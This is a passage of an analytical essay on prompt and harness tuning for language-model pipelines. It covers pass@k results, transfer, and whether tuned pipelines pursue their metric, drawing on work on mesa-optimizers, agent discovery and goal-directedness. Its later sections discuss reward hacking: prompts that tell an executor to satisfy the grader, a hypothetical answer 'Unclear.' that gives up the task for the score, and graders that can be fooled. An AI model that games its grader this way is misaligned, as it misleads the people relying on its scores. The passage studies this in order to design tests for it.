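and pass@$k$ is the average of this figure over all the tasks. The product of fractions is the chance that $k$ attempts, picked at random from the $n$, are all failures. For a task with one success in four attempts, pass@1 is 1/4, pass@2 is 1 − (3/4 × 2/3) = 1/2, and pass@4 is 1.

Suppose system A always solves half of its tasks and never solves the others, while system B has a 20% chance of solving any task on each attempt. A scores 50% regardless of the number of attempts, while B scores 20% with one attempt and about 89% with ten. A is better for a user who will see one answer, but B is better if a checker can pick the correct answer out of ten, or if a developer wants successful runs to train a model on.

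Kim and colleagues used Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 5 as proposer, to tune one harness for GPT-OSS-20B on three classification datasets from the original Meta-Harness experiments. They compared GPT-OSS-20B in this harness with both GPT-OSS-20B and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B in the untuned harness, which only shows the model labelled examples. The figures are percentages of test tasks.

| Dataset | Attempts | 20B, untuned | 20B, tuned | 120B, untuned |
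|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease, diagnosis | 1 | 82.08 | 84.66 | 85.08 |
| | 64 | 95.75 | 94.81 | 95.75 |
| LawBench, criminal charges | 1 | 18.86 | 44.00 | 27.95 |
| | 64 | 53.00 | 56.00 | 60.00 |
| USPTO, chemical reactions | 1 | 6.25 | 9.64 | 16.94 |
| | 64 | 28.00 | 32.00 | 35.00 |

On LawBench, the tuned 20B system beat the untuned 120B system by 16.05 points with one attempt, but the 120B system took the lead at 11 attempts and was 4 points ahead at 64. The untuned 20B system solved 53 of the 100 tasks at least once, and the tuned version solved 49 of those plus 7 new ones. Those 49 tasks account for 21.02 points of the 25.14-point gain from tuning at one attempt, so most of the improvement was elicitation, meaning that the system more reliably solved tasks it could already solve.

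Four points on LawBench is only four tasks, but the tuned system also trailed the larger model at 64 attempts on the other two datasets. The counts of new and lost tasks are less certain. A system with a 1% chance of solving a task will fail all 64 attempts about half the time, so the untuned system may have been able to solve some of the seven new tasks. The tuned harness also rebuilt its memory of labelled examples for each attempt, which made the attempts more varied. When Kim and colleagues had it reuse one memory for every attempt, it solved 53 LawBench tasks, the same number as before tuning, and its single-attempt accuracy hardly changed.

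### Evidence the untuned pipeline never found

Tuning has more room to expand what a search pipeline can answer, because better code can bring the model information it would otherwise never see. Kim and colleagues also tuned a HotpotQA harness for Qwen3 8B, leaving the model's weights unchanged. One question depended on the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The untuned harness repeated the original question as its second query, so it never retrieved the page about George Litto in 128 attempts, and the model reported that the producer was not mentioned. The tuned harness searched instead for the linking name it had just found. It retrieved the page in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

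Such cases were too rare to close the gap with a stronger model on hard tasks. Kim and colleagues used the benchmarks' own difficulty labels and gave each system 128 attempts. Of the 41 hard HotpotQA questions, untuned Qwen3 8B solved 29 (70.73%) at least once, two tuned versions solved 29 (70.73%) and 30 (73.17%), and untuned Qwen3 32B solved 32 (78.05%). The larger model therefore led by two or three questions.

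Tuning for hard questions did not improve coverage. When Kim and colleagues put more hard questions in the search set, single-attempt accuracy on such questions rose from 56.88% to 59.28%, almost matching the 32B model's 59.51%, but coverage at 128 attempts stayed at 73.17%.

The results were better on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. GPT-OSS-120B solved 82.54% of the 63 hard tasks at least once before tuning and between 88.89% and 92.06% afterwards, a gain of four to six tasks. Tuning did expand the range of tasks the agent could solve, but raising the untuned model's reasoning setting worked at least as well, also reaching 92.06%.

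### Format, knowledge and conflicting needs

Some gains come from matching the format the scorer requires. When Qwen3 32B was asked which of two bands formed first, it replied "Marcy Playground was formed first." The reply scored zero under exact match because the reference answer is only the band's name. The 32B model scored below the 8B model under exact match with one attempt, so Kim and colleagues switched to a scorer that accepts a correct answer inside a longer sentence. A prompt that asks for the name alone could raise the exact-match score considerably without making the answers more accurate.

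Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, argue that tuning can fix errors of format and instruction but can't supply knowledge the model lacks. On 190 graduate-level science questions with Qwen3.8-flash, GEPA tried 28 revisions and accepted none. In another test, they cut off the model's replies at 150 tokens, and no optimizer could raise the score from its floor.

GEPA did better with GPT-6 on a financial analysis task, raising the score from 0.70 to 0.89. The tuned prompt included rules derived from feedback on failures, and these rules matched the scoring rubric. Yang and Li attribute 0.035 of the gain to these rules and the rest to better instructions. Their explanation is plausible, but the exact split is unreliable because they report a total gain of 0.14 when their scores differ by 0.19, and most of their tests used only 20 held-out examples.

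Another limit is that one prompt has to serve every input. *p1* (2026) points out that different mathematics problems can benefit from different prompts. Over a large, mixed training set, these differences cancel out, so the candidate prompts get nearly equal average scores and the optimizer has little basis for choosing among them. In instruction following, by contrast, a good prompt tends to help many examples. This difference between tasks may be one reason GEPA's gains were larger on some benchmarks than on others.

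Gains for one agent may not extend to several working together. In *MAS-PromptBench*, GEPA improved single agents on all five tasks, but with multiple agents the results ranged from large gains to severe drops, depending on the task and on how the agents were connected.

### Tuning compared with trying again

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave harness search and simple retries five attempts each per task on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. For the harness search, they used an optimizer called Agentic Harness Engineering, which, like Meta-Harness, revises a harness based on records of its runs. They averaged the results over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

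| Use of the budget | Without unit tests | With unit tests, solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Revising one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Revising a separate harness for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

When the model had no unit tests and had to judge its own work, revising a shared harness did slightly worse than leaving it unchanged. With tests, revising the answers worked better than revising the harness. Wang and colleagues also report a wider gap, 82.0% for independent attempts against 69.7% for a single attempt with the tuned harness. That comparison favors the independent attempts, because the tests had already picked the best of the five. The 3-point gap between 82.0% and 79.0% is a fairer comparison.

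A tuned harness could still be worth its cost if it helped with later tasks, since a developer has to pay for retries on every task. Wang and colleagues tested this by tuning on 45 tasks, choosing a harness on 10 more and testing it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after tuning. With so few test tasks, they could have missed a small gain, but they found no sign of a large one.

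Terminal-Bench may leave little for a harness to improve, because a command line and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks the models can solve. Revising the harness helped much more on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 77.5 with an agent that revised its own tools, notes and procedures during each game, and 43.3 with one that kept the same harness and refined its play. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the averages were 38.2 and 21.1. Both agents had a budget of 2,000 actions. In one game, Terra scored 100 with harness revision and 11.8 without it.

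The harness was optimized at inference time, so the result shows that on unfamiliar tasks a better harness can help more than further attempts, but not that a harness tuned in advance would help with a new game.

### Which models benefit

Both the model that writes the changes and the model that uses them can affect the gain. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied the two roles separately. Seven models took turns as proposer, writing reusable instructions called skills and, on one benchmark, also editing prompts and memories. The average gains from the best and worst proposers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. On SkillsBench, changes written by the small Qwen3.5-9B produced a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for those written by Claude Opus 4.6.

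Ursekar and colleagues had found much larger differences between proposers than Lin and colleagues did. Ursekar's optimizers started from deliberately weak harnesses and could rewrite nearly everything, whereas Lin's could not change the tools or the order of execution. A strong proposer probably matters more when there is more code to redesign.

The choice of executor made a larger difference. Each cell gives the untuned pass rate, followed by the gain in points from the best of three proposers.

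| Benchmark | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.6% (+4.4) | 20.7% (+19.3) | 26.2% (+15.8) | 66.0% (+2.4) | 73.2% (+2.8) | 74.2% (+2.6) |
| MCP-Atlas | 3.6% (+1.0) | 25.0% (+4.3) | 28.0% (+7.0) | 42.4% (+3.6) | 54.0% (+3.2) | 61.0% (+3.6) |
| SkillsBench | 0.0% (+5.8) | 4.7% (+1.1) | 0.0% (+7.0) | 5.8% (+15.1) | 24.4% (+3.5) | 25.6% (+5.8) |

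Lin and colleagues conclude that weak models benefit least and mid-strength models most. But the weakest model, Qwen3-32B, had the smallest gain only on MCP-Atlas. It gained more than any of the Claude models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and as much as Opus 4.6 on SkillsBench.

The run records show why a weak model can fail to benefit from good guidance. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B opened at least one skill in 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus 4.6. When it did open one, it followed the guidance only 14% of the time, according to a language-model judge, compared with 76% for Opus 4.6. In one run, it treated a procedure as a finished script and stopped after the first failure, although the skill listed other steps to try.

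### Transfer to other models and tasks

Prompts can carry over to a different model. Agrawal and colleagues tuned GEPA's prompts on Qwen3 8B, then used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-4.1 Mini's average on six tests rose from 53.03% to 62.03%, compared with 65.22% for prompts tuned on that model. About half of the gain came from HotpotQA, which rose from 38.00% to 65.67%. The two mathematics tests rose by only 3.3 and 1.1 points. Advice to search for the missing document is about the task, so it can help any model that would otherwise repeat the question.

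Tuned harnesses transfer inconsistently between models. *VERSE* (2026) reports that ten harnesses tuned for one executor model on software tasks produced an average gain close to zero when used with another. One that did transfer included a new editing tool, reminders to edit and test the code, and fixes for two common errors. The paper's explanation is that changes transfer when they repair mistakes many models make rather than adjust to one model's habits.

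That would fit a result in *HarnessCompass* (2026), where a harness tuned with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8%. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), a harness that Meta-Harness had tuned with Opus 4.6 raised the weaker Haiku 4.5's score only from 30.0% to 30.2%, while the paper's own optimizer added 5.6 points. Both of the larger gains came from the optimizer that the paper was presenting.

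Transfer to new tasks is also uneven. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* tuned agents on one group of Terminal-Bench tasks, then tested them on 22 tasks that included a new group. The untuned agent passed 56.8%, GEPA's version 54.5% and Meta-Harness's version 68.2%. The paper attributes the difference to GEPA's task-specific advice and Meta-Harness's more general changes. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), an analysis of several optimizers, also found that an advantage on one benchmark often disappears on another. Edits that made prompts more complex tended to go with worse results in mathematics and multi-step questions, but this correlation doesn't show that the complexity caused them.

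Kim and colleagues tested their tuned classification harness on three new datasets, giving it labelled examples from each. With 64 attempts, it scored below the untuned harness on all three, by 6.00 points on financial terms, 8.00 on emotions and 11.33 on banking requests. With a single attempt, it had a small lead on financial terms and emotions, but it lost that lead by the second attempt.

This could happen because the tuned harness's code chooses a prompt based on the number of possible labels and their average length. For a long list of short labels, it uses a prompt that allows several answers, which suits LawBench because one case can involve several charges. The banking dataset also has many short labels, but each request has only one correct label. When a customer wrote "I need a new card and I live in the United States," the system returned both `order_physical_card` and `country_support`.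 The answer counted as wrong because only `country_support` was correct.

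## Whether a tuned pipeline pursues its metric

On the banking requests in Kim and colleagues' transfer test, the tuned harness sometimes returned two labels where the metric accepted only one. The harness received no scores while it ran, so it couldn't detect that its rule had begun to do harm. Its failure to stop therefore isn't evidence about whether it was trying to score well, because a failure to adapt is evidence about a system's aims only if the system could detect the change. Researchers also disagree about what it takes to have an aim, so the same pipeline can count as having one under some accounts but not others.

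### Search, control and bounded services

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is a search of this kind, and it sometimes produces a model that runs a search of its own. In that case, the base objective is the one training used to select the model, and the mesa-objective (from the Greek for "below") is the one the model uses to select its outputs.

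A system's mesa-objective, the goal it has learned to pursue, can differ from the objective it was trained on without anyone noticing during training. Suppose an agent is trained in mazes where every door is red, and earns a reward for reaching a door. It may have learned to look for doors or to look for red things, and its training score would be the same. The difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. Many learned systems have no mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues compare them to plants, which follow routines that evolution selected and don't plan as people do. People sometimes plan things that evolution did not select for, such as having no children.

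For a tuned pipeline, the base objective is the metric. Some pipelines are also optimizers themselves, in the sense that they run their own search. For example, if an AFlow workflow rewrites its code until the model's own tests pass, its objective is to pass those tests, and that objective may differ from the metric used to select the workflow.

Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* that people use the word "optimizer" for two clusters of things that should be separated, though the post gives examples rather than a formal definition. Selection compares candidates, as a prompt optimizer compares prompts. A thermostat, a standard example of control, reacts to each temperature reading to keep the room near a target, without comparing alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection. Demski accepts that it is sensible to exclude bottle caps, but objects that the definition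 also excludes much more powerful optimizers. The objection matters for pipelines because a query module that reads the passages, identifies missing information and searches for it works more like a thermostat than like a search over candidates.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) questions the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent with a utility function. Its alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, is a collection of systems that each do a particular job. In this view, agents are "a class of service-providing products" (quoted in the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*). Drexler made the same point in a talk at the EA Global conference, saying that a technology base is not inherently an agent. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) describes each service as producing bounded results with bounded resources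 in bounded time.

The two-module question-answering pipeline fits that description well. It makes a fixed number of calls, returns an answer and stops. These bounds limit how much it could do to raise a score, but they don't establish what it is trying to do, since a model can still use its last call to please a grader.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that doesn't require looking inside the system. It defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a water pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

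Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75% of the time. The two chances swap, so a mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the ice should choose left. A mouse with a fixed habit of going right would carry on as before.

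A further intervention separates the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenters make the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse no longer has any reason to respond to changes in the ice, because its position mattered to it only as a means to the cheese. The same kind of test could show whether a pipeline pursues good searches for their own sake or only because they lead to a high score.

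The test assumes that the system can learn about the change. The mouse could learn from repeated trials and a person could be told, but a thermostat can't learn in either way. If somebody rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would go on switching it as before. Designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, though, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, they count the training process together with the policy it produces as an agent, but the frozen policy alone generally is not one.

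A frozen prompt is only partly comparable to the frozen policy. The pipeline's text and code stay the same, but the language model that executes it can still respond to new information in its input, and in this respect it is closer to the person than to the thermostat. If the input describes a change, the model can alter its answer at once, with the same weights and tuned instructions.

The result can also depend on how much of the system one considers. In actor-critic learning, a form of reinforcement learning, an actor chooses the action that a critic rates highest, while the critic tries to predict the reward. The actor responds to the critic's ratings but not directly to how the world produces rewards. Kenton and colleagues show that a diagram that treats only the critic as an agent would wrongly imply that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. An observer could make the same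 kind of mistake by looking only at an executor that follows its prompt, or only at the optimizer that rewrites the prompt to raise the score.

### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

Kenton and colleagues' test sorts systems into agents and non-agents. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a number instead. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to something when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares how well a goal predicts a system's choices with how well random guessing does:

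$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour and $U$ is the utility function, which represents the goal under test. Each $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available when the system makes it, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. For each level of success at $U$, the models of behaviour $\pi'$ include the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. The measure uses whichever of these models predicts the system best.

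Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so the average logarithm of its predictions is

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50.$$

Random guessing gives $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. If the mouse's choices had no effect on whether it got the cheese, its MEG would be zero.

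MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. MEG fell as they made the agent's actions more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area and kept the agent's behaviour optimal, because more behaviours would then succeed by chance. A high score on an easy metric is therefore weak evidence that a pipeline is pursuing that metric.

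MEG gives a different result from Kenton and colleagues' test for a frozen pipeline. If a pipeline picks the right one of two candidate answers 80% of the time, and either answer is equally likely to be right, the calculation for the mouse applies unchanged and the pipeline's MEG for accuracy is 0.19. The value is the same even if the pipeline only follows rules that an optimizer left behind and would never respond to a change in the metric.

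Suppose the right answer is always the longer of the two, and we test for brevity instead of accuracy. The pipeline picks the shorter answer only 20% of the time, but its MEG for brevity is also 0.19, because the measure gives the same value for systematically failing at a goal as for systematically achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple fix, which is to make the value negative when a system does worse than chance. The same behavior then has a value of 0.19 for accuracy and −0.19 for brevity.

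The measure has other limits for language models. Any system with fixed responses has the maximum MEG with respect to its own output, so measuring how strongly a model is directed towards the exact text it writes would not be informative. Instructions also have to count as part of the goal. Otherwise, a model told to be brief on half the questions and thorough on the rest would appear to have no goal for length. MEG also describes behaviour only in the situations tested. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues could help to separate real goals from ones that fit the behaviour so far.

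Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, suggest a measure that is easier to compute. It compares how likely a policy is to result from optimizing a randomly chosen reward with how likely it is to result from picking actions at random. In experiments with LLaMA-2-7B, they trained a classifier to tell models apart by how sparse their training signal had been. The measure addresses whether a system looks goal-directed in general, so it would need adapting to show whether a pipeline pursues a particular metric.

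### How fully language models pursue a stated goal

A model can fail at a task because it isn't able to do it or because it doesn't make full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{capable}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]},$$

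where $R$ is the result on the task and $R_{\text{capable}}$ is the result the model would get by fully using its abilities. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of its abilities would give 18 cm, and it actually reaches 17 cm, then GD = 2/3. A model that measures blocks badly can still get a GD of 1, as long as it measures them as well as it can.

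To estimate $R_{\text{capable}}$, Everitt and colleagues tested each part of a task separately. In one test, the model only had to estimate a block's height from an unlimited number of noisy measurements. They then simulated how well the model would build a tower if its estimates were equally good there. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height and building them, with a 20% chance that an action would fail and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

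Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but it did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement, so its goal-directedness was lower. The models' ranking was fairly consistent across tasks.

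Everitt and colleagues also changed the prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model did better on the tower task when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

An optimizer could raise GD with either a rule about the task, such as "Measure each block five times", or a stated aim, such as "do whatever gets the tallest tower". Both could lead to more measurements and taller towers, so an increase in GD after tuning would not show which one was responsible. GD also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have given a model other aims, such as finishing quickly, which could compete with the one in the prompt.

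*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. GPT-OSS-20B moved one step at a time through grid mazes shown as text. On 300 random grids with ten attempts each, it made the best possible move 97.3% of the time on 7×7 grids and 78.7% on 15×15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

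Their most useful experiment for this question tested whether the model would collect a key it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. This drop resembles what Kenton and colleagues test for, since the model mostly stopped collecting the key once doing so no longer helped. The remaining 17% suggests a habit, possibly from the many games in which keys are worth having.

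In a third version, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, while an indifferent agent would be expected to do so in about half. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, but with 100 pairs of runs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues then trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activations. The probes identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and its goal near their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct on the reconstructed map. The researchers see this as evidence that many failures came from an inaccurate internal representation of the maze rather than a lack of effort. Some of the agreement could be chance, because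 in an open grid two of the four moves often lead closer to the goal.

The probes could also predict the model's next move with 66.5% accuracy after it had reasoned, compared with 41.5% before and 25% for random guessing. But finding information in the activations doesn't prove that the model uses it. Replacing activations with ones from a different maze changed the model's moves only when the researchers did it in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text.

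### Four systems under two tests

These accounts suggest two tests for a pipeline. A developer can change the metric and see whether the pipeline's answers change, which shows whether it responds to the score. The developer can also block the pipeline's usual route to a result while leaving another open, which shows whether it pursues the result or repeats a procedure. Neither test is enough alone, because a pipeline that gets around an obstacle may be pursuing the right answer rather than the score.

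In an invented example, an optimizer has tuned the two-module pipeline for accuracy, and a user asks how many people live in the archipelago that includes Caniçal. The developer then replaces the accuracy metric with a brevity metric, which scores each answer as 1 divided by its number of words, whether or not the answer is right.

| Possible answer | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| "About 250,000 people live in Madeira, the archipelago that includes Caniçal." | 1 | 0.09 |
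| "About 250,000." | 1 | 0.50 |
| "Unclear." | 0 | 1.00 |

A frozen pipeline that gives the first answer before the switch will also give it afterwards, because nothing in its input has changed. Its brevity score is 0.09 and would stay there as long as the developer left the prompts alone.

Suppose the frozen pipeline's prompt also states that a grader will score the answer for accuracy. If the developer changes the scoring program but not this sentence, the answer again stays the same, because the executor still has the old description. If the developer updates the sentence to describe the brevity metric, the executor can respond at once. "About 250,000." would be a compromise that still does the task, while "Unclear." would give up the task for the score. Which of the two it gives is more informative than the shortening itself, because a model that is simply being cooperative might also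 shorten its answer.

A frozen pipeline can run a scorer instead of having one described in a prompt. Suppose it writes all three answers and returns the one its scorer rates highest. It returns one of the two correct answers if the scorer checks accuracy against the retrieved passages, and "Unclear." if it uses the brevity scorer. The prompts and the executor's three drafts are the same in both cases. A line of ordinary code makes the pipeline as a whole respond to the metric, even if the executor has no information about how the code selects an answer.

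If the optimizer is still running, the first answers after the switch are as long as before. Then the proposer suggests an instruction such as "Reply with one word," the average score jumps, and the optimizer keeps the new prompt. The executor may now answer "250,000", which happens to be right. GEPA will also keep the old advice about searching for the larger place, even though it doesn't serve the new metric, because the score is already at its maximum and GEPA discards edits that don't raise it.

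In the other test, the metric is still accuracy, but the search engine loses its page about Madeira. A page about Portugal's regions contains the same figure. The table gives the likely response to each test, based on how the systems work, not on experiments.

| System | If the metric changes | If the usual route is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen pipeline | No response | May find the other page if the executor thinks of a suitable query |
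| Frozen pipeline told the metric | Responds when someone updates the description | The same, or may guess a figure that the grader would accept |
| Frozen pipeline with a scorer | Returns a different draft at once | Returns the best draft, which may still be wrong |
| Pipeline with its optimizer running | Changes its prompts over several rounds | Looks for instructions that work with the pages that remain |

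The plain frozen pipeline can therefore do well when its route is blocked and still not respond to a new metric. Its executor may adapt to answer the question it was given, which is goal-directedness towards the task. How far it can adapt depends on the surrounding code, which here allows only two searches. A failure would also be hard to interpret. The maze experiments suggest that a model can make a wrong move because it has misread the situation, so the tester should first check that the executor could have noticed the other page.

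The running optimizer adapts more slowly but can change more. A single failed question gives it little information, but a series of similar failures could lead it to rewrite the query instructions. Kenton and colleagues would count the optimizer and executor together as an agent, even if the executor only follows each new prompt.

### Task rules or a sentence about the score

There are good reasons to expect tuned prompts to contain mostly useful rules for the task. An instruction to search for the larger place gives the executor a specific step to follow, which an instruction to score well does not. GEPA's search advice also helped a second model that wasn't involved in the tuning, as one would expect of advice about the task. The tuned prompt that told its executor to maximize reward also had a shortened version that omitted that phrase but kept the procedure.

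Everitt and colleagues' results suggest the same. If telling a model to try harder only partly closes the gap between what it does and what it can do, a specific instruction may close more of it, and an optimizer would then tend to keep that instruction. On this view, the frozen pipeline resembles the plants in Hubinger and colleagues' comparison. It carries out routines favoured by a selection process, and the aim belongs to that process.

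But the comparison with plants understates what the executor can already do. Evolution had to produce brains before any organism could plan. A prompt optimizer starts with a model that can pursue a goal described in words, as GPT-OSS-20B did when it fetched the key to open the door. Meta-Harness relies on the same ability in its proposer. To make the executor pursue the score, the optimizer only has to write one sentence giving it that goal.

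An optimizer is most likely to keep such a sentence when the metric rewards something hard to reduce to rules. If a language model grades the answers and what it scores highly varies from question to question, "work out what the grader wants and provide it" could do better than a long list of instructions. The advantage should grow with the executor's ability to predict the grader and with the amount of information about grading in the prompt, which developers sometimes supply themselves.

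A prompt with a rule about searching and a prompt with an instruction to satisfy the grader could get the same score on held-out data and still lead to different behavior later. The rule does only what it describes, and becomes useless or harmful when conditions change. The instruction can apply to situations that the optimizer never tested, including ones where the grader can be fooled. The executor's earlier training may limit this, since models also learn to be helpful and honest, and a line in a prompt may not override that. Arghal and colleagues' useless key example shows that habits from training can persist even when they conflict with the goal in a prompt, but it is a much simpler case than a conflict between honesty and a score.

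The rule-based account fits most of the tuned prompts described so far, but it doesn't apply to all frozen pipelines. Whether it fits depends on the prompt and the metric, and a single edit to a pipeline can change the answer.

### What experiments on tuned pipelines have tested

Agrawal and colleagues inverted GEPA's metric, and Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues corrupted TextGrad's scores. Both times, the tuned prompts followed the altered scores, which directly supports the claim that a pipeline follows its metric while an optimizer is running. Biddulph and Carroll deleted the hacking instructions from frozen prompts, and the executor hacked less. Much of the hacking therefore depended on those instructions, but the test doesn't show whether they gave the executor a procedure or an aim, because deleting either would reduce hacking.

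The experiments on goal-directedness tested systems other than tuned pipelines. Everitt and colleagues tested models without any surrounding pipeline, Arghal and colleagues tested one model in mazes, and MacDermott and colleagues tested policies in a grid world. Extrapolating their results to tuned pipelines is reasonable for the general ability to follow a stated goal, since the executor in a pipeline is the same kind of model. The extrapolation is much weaker for the effect of tuning, because none of the three studies varied tuning.

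A plain frozen pipeline won't respond to a change in its metric if the change never reaches its input. An experiment is needed to find out what happens when its input does describe the change. A developer could tune a pipeline for accuracy several times, freeze each result, and add the same note to every prompt: "The grader now counts only the number of words." The note should state a fact rather than ask for short answers, because any model that follows instructions would obey a request.

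The developer should also give the note to the untuned pipeline. If the tuned pipelines gave up accuracy for brevity more often than the untuned one, tuning would have made them more responsive to the score. If they did so less often, the tuned rules would be keeping them on the original task. The developer could also compare tuned prompts that mention a grader with those that don't, and repeat the test without the Madeira page to see which pipelines still look for the answer.
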